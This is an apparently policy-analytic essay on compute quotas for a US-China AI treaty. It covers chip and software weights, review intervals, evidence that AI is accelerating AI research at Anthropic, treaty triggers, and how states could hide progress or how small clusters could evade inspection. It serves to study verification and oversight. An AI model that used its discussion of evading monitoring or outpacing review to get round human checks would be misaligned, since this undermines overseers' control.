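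Once someone has trained a dangerous model, catch-up progress determines how soon others can do the same. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Catch-up estimates should therefore determine how small an undeclared cluster inspectors need to look for, while the quotas should follow frontier progress.

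### Ignoring the difference

The simplest approach is to give both states quotas in TPP and apply the same software weight to both. Neither state has to reveal its training methods, and a state that improves its software keeps the whole advantage over a rival that doesn't. If the common weight follows the best methods, the review interval can stay at the six-month default.

If progress runs at 10× a year, the follower will object that its equal quota is worth less than a third of its rival's. It may refuse to sign, and a promise that the gap will probably close won't reassure it if the leader is also restricting distillation and chip exports.

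The parties could answer this objection once, in the opening allocation. For example, the follower could start with 1.7 times the leader's quota, and its extra share could shrink until the two quotas are equal after two years. With reviews every six months, the ratio would fall by about 12% each time. Because the schedule is fixed, neither state could change it by hiding progress. The follower might catch up early and be ahead for a while, so parties with a strict ceiling should lower the leader's quota to fit the extra share under it.

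### Weighting chips only

A chip weight would correct for differences in memory, networking and perhaps utilization, and inspectors could check it by testing chips. Chips also change more slowly than training methods, and both states would find it easier to hand over a chip than their training code.

However, the weight might not help the state that asks for it. If Chinese negotiators argued that Ascend chips are worth less than their TPP, American negotiators could point to the memory bandwidth in the table above. Counting utilization would raise China's allowance for training, but counting memory would reduce its allowance for running agents.

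Utilization also depends partly on software. Epoch AI notes that the software for running models can change a chip's real speed by more than a factor of ten. A state could lower its chip's score by submitting badly tuned code, and it would lose allowance if it later improved that code. To prevent this, the review body should tune the tests itself and count the best speed that anyone achieves.

Reviewers could set the memory and networking parts of the weight once for each new chip. They would have to retest utilization at least every six months, because CANN could improve quickly as more Chinese laboratories use it. In the earlier illustration, a holder that received 1.6 times as many chips to make up for low utilization would have 1.6 times as many as it should once the software matured. Leaving utilization out of the weight avoids this but is somewhat unfair to CANN users while the software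 is behind.

### Weighting each state's chips and software

Only a separate software weight for each state would give both parties equal effective compute at each review. In the 10× example, the leader would get 10,000 H100-equivalents and the follower about 31,600.

This treatment rewards inefficiency. The follower gets three times as many chips because its methods are worse, and it loses the extra chips as its methods improve, so it has little reason to improve them where reviewers can see. Meanwhile, it can use the extra chips for experiments. The weights would also penalize the leader for protecting its methods. If American companies blocked distillation and the Chinese lag grew from six months to nine, China's quota would rise by 78%.

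Both states would gain by understating their efficiency, since hiding three months of progress would raise either state's quota by 78%. The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how widely the parties could disagree. If they treated the estimates as software lags, a two-month lag would justify a quota of about 14,700 for China, and an eight-month lag about 46,400. Today DeepSeek benefits from looking close to the frontier, and Washington can cite the longer lag as evidence that export controls work. Under state-specific weights, DeepSeek would have reason to argue for the longer lag and Washington for the shorter one.

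An accurate measurement would also expose secrets. The review body would need to train test models with each state's best methods, and some of its staff would come from the other state. The parties could instead let each state run the tests itself and report only the compute used. That would better protect its secrets, but it would also make it easier for the state to hide progress by using last year's methods.

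The weights would need very frequent reviews. If the follower caught up completely within six months, its effective compute would reach ten times the intended level, while the leader's would reach only 3.2 times. The follower's effective compute would double every 1.8 months, compared with every 3.6 months when software improves 10× a year. Reviewers would barely have time to measure the weights before they were out of date, so this is the worst of the four treatments for a treaty between rivals.

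### Sharing methods or hardware

The parties could reduce the difference instead of correcting for it. Plan A would do this through "total research transparency". As Buteau summarizes it, research findings and algorithmic improvements would become public, so a laboratory would gain less from racing ahead in secret.

*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares total transparency with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, developers could redact some of what they publish. Under algorithmic security, they would keep their methods secret but could still train new models. The third alternative is a ban on compute-intensive AI research, which inspectors could enforce through declarations and visits without seeing any algorithms. Total transparency does the most to inform public debate about whether a model is safe, but developers could not keep their methods secret.

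Transparency wouldn't remove the gap. If the follower read about each method immediately but needed three months to train a model with it, the leader's advantage would fall from 3.2× to 1.8× with algorithms improving 10× a year, or from 1.7× to 1.3× at 3× a year. Some advantages, such as code written for one kind of chip or a large collection of practice environments, are also hard to publish in a useful form. Methods that are useful only in very large training runs help a follower only if its quota allows such runs.

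The political obstacles are serious. *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author works at METR, argues that total transparency would require companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. It expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. An auditor who checks methods in confidence can help measure progress more accurately, but this does not make the parties more equal.

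Publication also helps people outside the agreement. Buteau objects that after years of public progress, a state that broke the agreement might need far less compute to build something dangerous. The quota would then reach its floor, below which inspectors can't reliably find hidden sites, and more people would be able to use the compute they hid. Sharing methods only among the parties would reduce this risk, though methods known to every major laboratory in two countries might not stay secret for long.

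If laboratories shared their methods, reviewers could use one software weight for everyone and see new techniques before they appear in finished models. That would shorten the delay in each review, but it wouldn't justify a longer interval between reviews, because laboratories that build on each other's work might progress faster. If sharing raised the growth of effective compute from 10× to 20× a year, it would double every 2.8 months instead of every 3.6.

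Sharing hardware would be less risky than publishing methods, because inspectors can count chips and the quota already limits them. If China could fill its quota with B300s, it would save about $279 million per 10,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's prices, and the parties would have little left to dispute about utilization. Reviewers would need to revisit the chip weight only when a new generation went on sale. But US policy is moving in the opposite direction. The Business Times reports that a rule that took effect on 19 November imposes license requirements to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. China would also have to trust the US to keep supplying the chips, so it would probably keep building its own.

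## Shortening the interval if AI speeds up algorithmic research

The review intervals so far are based on software improving at a steady rate. The rate may not stay steady, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. Even under a fixed chip quota, better software lets a holder run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further.

### Does the feedback accelerate or fade?

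New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns parameter, *ρ*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles once.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the pace of research, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*ρ*) times as much effort as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes each time by a factor of

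2^(1/*ρ*) / 2 = 2^(1/*ρ* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *ρ* is above 1, and more time if *ρ* is below 1. The table starts from 10× a year and gives the length of each doubling in months.

| *ρ* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

People still do much of the research, and a review body can't observe *ρ* directly, but it can check whether doubling times are getting shorter.

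### Evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up algorithmic research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

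Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

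METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more when the speedup began in late 2025. AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI does, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each kind of task on a six-level scale. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the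 work fully autonomously. The rise is too large to dismiss, but if a holder's own model does the rating, a treaty body should have people check a sample.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that is close to a treaty trigger. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. One day earlier, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both statements can be true, because the documentation was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about the company's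 overall pace.

Anthropic may have met the threshold months before it said so. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic called a higher figure plausible in the private version, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold, almost four months before the November filing. If a treaty trigger came equally late, a quota would drift by 2.1× with progress of 10× a year, and by 3.8× with progress of 60× a year.

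### Evidence from OpenAI's code

In July 2026, Epoch AI published a study of Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool, whose code is public. The study covered the days when 41 core contributors worked on the code. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to make each accepted change, and Epoch AI used the median estimate.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those working days produced at least 24 hours' worth of unassisted work, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The earlier figure comes from only 101 working days, about two of which reached that level. In the third quarter of 2025, the share was 0.7% of 422 working days, so the rise looks steeper when measured from that quarter.

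Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or different code. For the typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The study supports the view that AI is speeding up software engineering, but it doesn't measure progress in training methods, which a quota has to correct for.

### What doubled progress means for a quota

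Doubling the rate of progress on a capability index greatly increases drift, because the index roughly follows the logarithm of effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and software improves 10×, effective compute grows 50× a year. Doubling the rate of progress raises that to 50², or 2,500×. If training compute still grows only 5×, software must be improving 500× a year. If software initially improves 3× a year, the same calculation gives 45×.

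These figures are too uncertain to use as planning rates because they describe one company and rely on benchmarks that are close to saturation. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, software that used to improve 10× a year would now improve about 48×, just inside the planning range of 2× to 50×. But if the Anthropic figure is right and applies to other holders, that range is already out of date.

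Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, makes a similar calculation and then estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Software has to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' labor and compute for experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times to account for the ideas that the faster pace has already used up. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

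Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labor has to speed up about fivefold to double progress, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eightfold. Anthropic had suggested something closer to fortyfold. With this much disagreement, a review body can't work out the rate of progress by asking researchers how much time AI saves them. In May, METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

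### What could slow the loop under a quota

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a quota limits it. In the model that weights labor and experiments equally, the pace of research is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

If software efficiency doubles while experiment compute stays fixed, labor doubles but research speeds up only 1.41×. The loop then accelerates only if *ρ* is above 2, rather than above 1. The actual threshold is probably between 1 and 2, because better methods also reduce the compute some experiments need. Two objections to runaway progress are stronger under a quota, because holders can't buy more chips: limited experiment compute slows research, and some gains appear only in large training runs.

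Research is also hard to divide, so ten researchers rarely get ten times as much done as one, and the same may apply to copies of an AI model. People can become the bottleneck too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits how quickly Anthropic can use what Claude writes. If AI makes 90% of a project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast.

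But if extra copies add little to research output, removing some reduces it only a little. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies, a quota that removes 90% of them cuts output by only 68%. Coordination problems are a reason to expect less acceleration when compute is plentiful, but they also make a quota less effective at slowing research.

A quota that holds capability constant can directly weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up algorithmic research. If the quota falls 10× a year while the compute needed to run a model falls 3.2×, the number of AI researchers a holder can run would shrink by about two thirds each year. This works only if the quota covers the compute that runs AI researchers, so the parties would have to ban AI research on the surplus chips they set aside for approved models.

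*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic has no cap on its compute, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The parties should expect a quota to slow the feedback loop between AI and algorithmic research, but they shouldn't assume the quota will stop it.

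### Triggers for a faster schedule

The parties can keep the six-month interval as the default and agree in advance on what would shorten it. The levels below are starting points for negotiation.

| What to measure | Level that sets off the trigger | Who reports it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute needed to pass the reference tasks | Falls 2.7× or more in three months (50× a year) | Review body, from test training runs | Review within 30 days and a faster monthly cut |
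| A holder's best capability score, including unreleased models | Grows 1.5 times as fast as its two-year average, in two quarterly readings | Evaluators based at the holder | Review within 30 days |
| Share of research that AI leads | Passes 25%, then 50% | Holder, with people re-rating a sample | Monthly instead of quarterly measurements |
| Share of the use quota spent on AI-run research | Doubles within six months | Inspectors, from usage logs | Monthly instead of quarterly measurements |
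| A holder's statements to investors or regulators | Says that AI has doubled its progress, or soon will | Any party | Review within 30 days |

The capability trigger has to apply to each holder separately, because METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would set it off but the all-developer estimate of 1.4 would not. Statements to investors are useful because companies risk legal penalties for misleading investors, but state laboratories don't make such statements.

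The new interval should depend on the measured rate of progress. To allow no more drift than six-month reviews do at 10× a year, the parties would need reviews every 3.4 months at 60× and every 2.2 months at 500×. Once a trigger has shortened the interval, it should stay short until two reviews in a row find slower progress, so that one low measurement doesn't lengthen it again.

More frequent reviews achieve little if holders still get six months' notice of each change. A trigger should therefore suspend the notice period for the use quota and raise its monthly cut from 17.5% to 28%, which matches progress of 50× a year. If the trigger was a false alarm, the quota will be about 24% too low after two months, and the body can restore it. The capacity quota can keep its slower schedule.

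Based on public evidence, Anthropic would already have set off at least three of these triggers, so an agreement that took effect now would probably have to start on the faster schedule.

### What the redactions mean for a review body

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that a review body would need to set a quota. The company said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That concern would be even greater between rival states.

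METR could publish its main conclusions anyway, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. A government is unlikely to give up chips on that basis. Inspectors from each party would have to see the full evidence under secure conditions, while the body published only the estimated rate and its range. To discourage secrecy, the body could assume progress of 50× a year for any holder that withheld evidence. After six months, that holder would have less than half the quota it would get at 10×.

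Outside reviewers also need a right of access. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It also warns that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

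Inspectors need to be independent of the companies they inspect. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A treaty body could ban its inspectors from working for a quota holder for a few years after they leave.

### Emergency changes in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has an emergency procedure that lets the Director-General immediately change a training threshold for thirty days. Keeping the change longer requires approval from the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Each member has a veto.

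The first step is fast enough, since a limit drifts only 1.2× in thirty days if software improves 10× a year, and 1.4× at 60×. The vote is the problem. Suppose software has improved for six months since the parties set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. To offset this, the Director-General lowers the limit by a factor of 3.2 at 10× a year, or 7.7 at 60×. If one member vetoes the change a month later, the old limit returns, and a run of 10^24 FLOP will have 3.8 or 11 times the effective compute the parties originally allowed. A holder in the middle of a 90-day run would have lost only a month.

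If progress stayed fast, the Director-General might have to make a change every month. Even if each had a 95% chance of approval, the chance of all twelve passing in a year would be only 54%. The member whose laboratories were improving fastest would have the most to gain from a veto.

Reversing the default would help. An emergency cut would stay in force until the next scheduled review unless all Council members voted to lift it. To make this acceptable, the parties could cap the Director-General's total cuts between reviews at, say, tenfold and let only the Council raise a limit. A tenfold cut would offset six months of progress at up to 100× a year.

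### When progress outruns any review

No review can correct for progress that nobody has measured yet. If the body takes four months to recognize an acceleration and another month to act, a quota drifts by 2.6× when progress is 10× a year, 5.5× when it is 60×, and 13× when it is 500×. Parties with a strict ceiling have to set the quota low enough from the start to allow for that drift.

Those who set the quotas shouldn't rely on forecasts to choose the margin. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment to infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of that much acceleration by November below 4%. A margin based on the 95th percentile of that forecast would have been too small.

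A standing authority to make cuts shortens the delay between a measurement and the cut that follows, but it doesn't speed up the measurement. If progress is so fast that even a large margin runs out between measurements, the parties have to slow the research.

The MIRI draft would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, among other methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other states might notice if a government recruited them for a secret program.

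There are good reasons to oppose these restrictions. A better training method can be a few pages of code, which inspectors can't count the way they count chips. Barnett concedes that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that states may refuse to open classified programs to inspectors. A state that obeyed the ban could then fall behind one that cheated. The ban would also be hard to limit to dangerous work, because the same efficiency gains make medical or scientific models cheaper, and safety researchers often study the same training methods. MIRI accepts that its agreement would mean giving up some of AI's benefits, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

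Automation further weakens restrictions on human researchers, since a government could use AI systems in place of the people inspectors interview. But these systems have to run on chips. As long as they need large monitored data centers, inspectors could look for them in usage logs or allow only approved models to run. The parties therefore have a reason to restrict automated research first, while it still needs that much compute, and to leave most human research alone unless the triggers show that this isn't enough.

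That opportunity may not last. Barnett warns that if algorithms keep improving, small unmonitored clusters may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored perform about 6.2 × 10^22 operations in 90 days at 50% utilization in 16-bit format. The table shows how long software progress would take to let such a cluster train a dangerous model.

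| Compute needed to train the model today | Software 2× a year | Software 10× a year | Software 60× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |

These times could be too short, because some gains may not carry over to such small runs. They could also be too long, because the owner could use 8-bit arithmetic, train for longer or distill a larger model. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so the parties can't calculate the date in advance.

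After that date, revising the quotas of declared holders no longer prevents the dangerous training run. The parties could lower the size at which clusters need monitoring, but inspectors would then have to search far more sites and might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.
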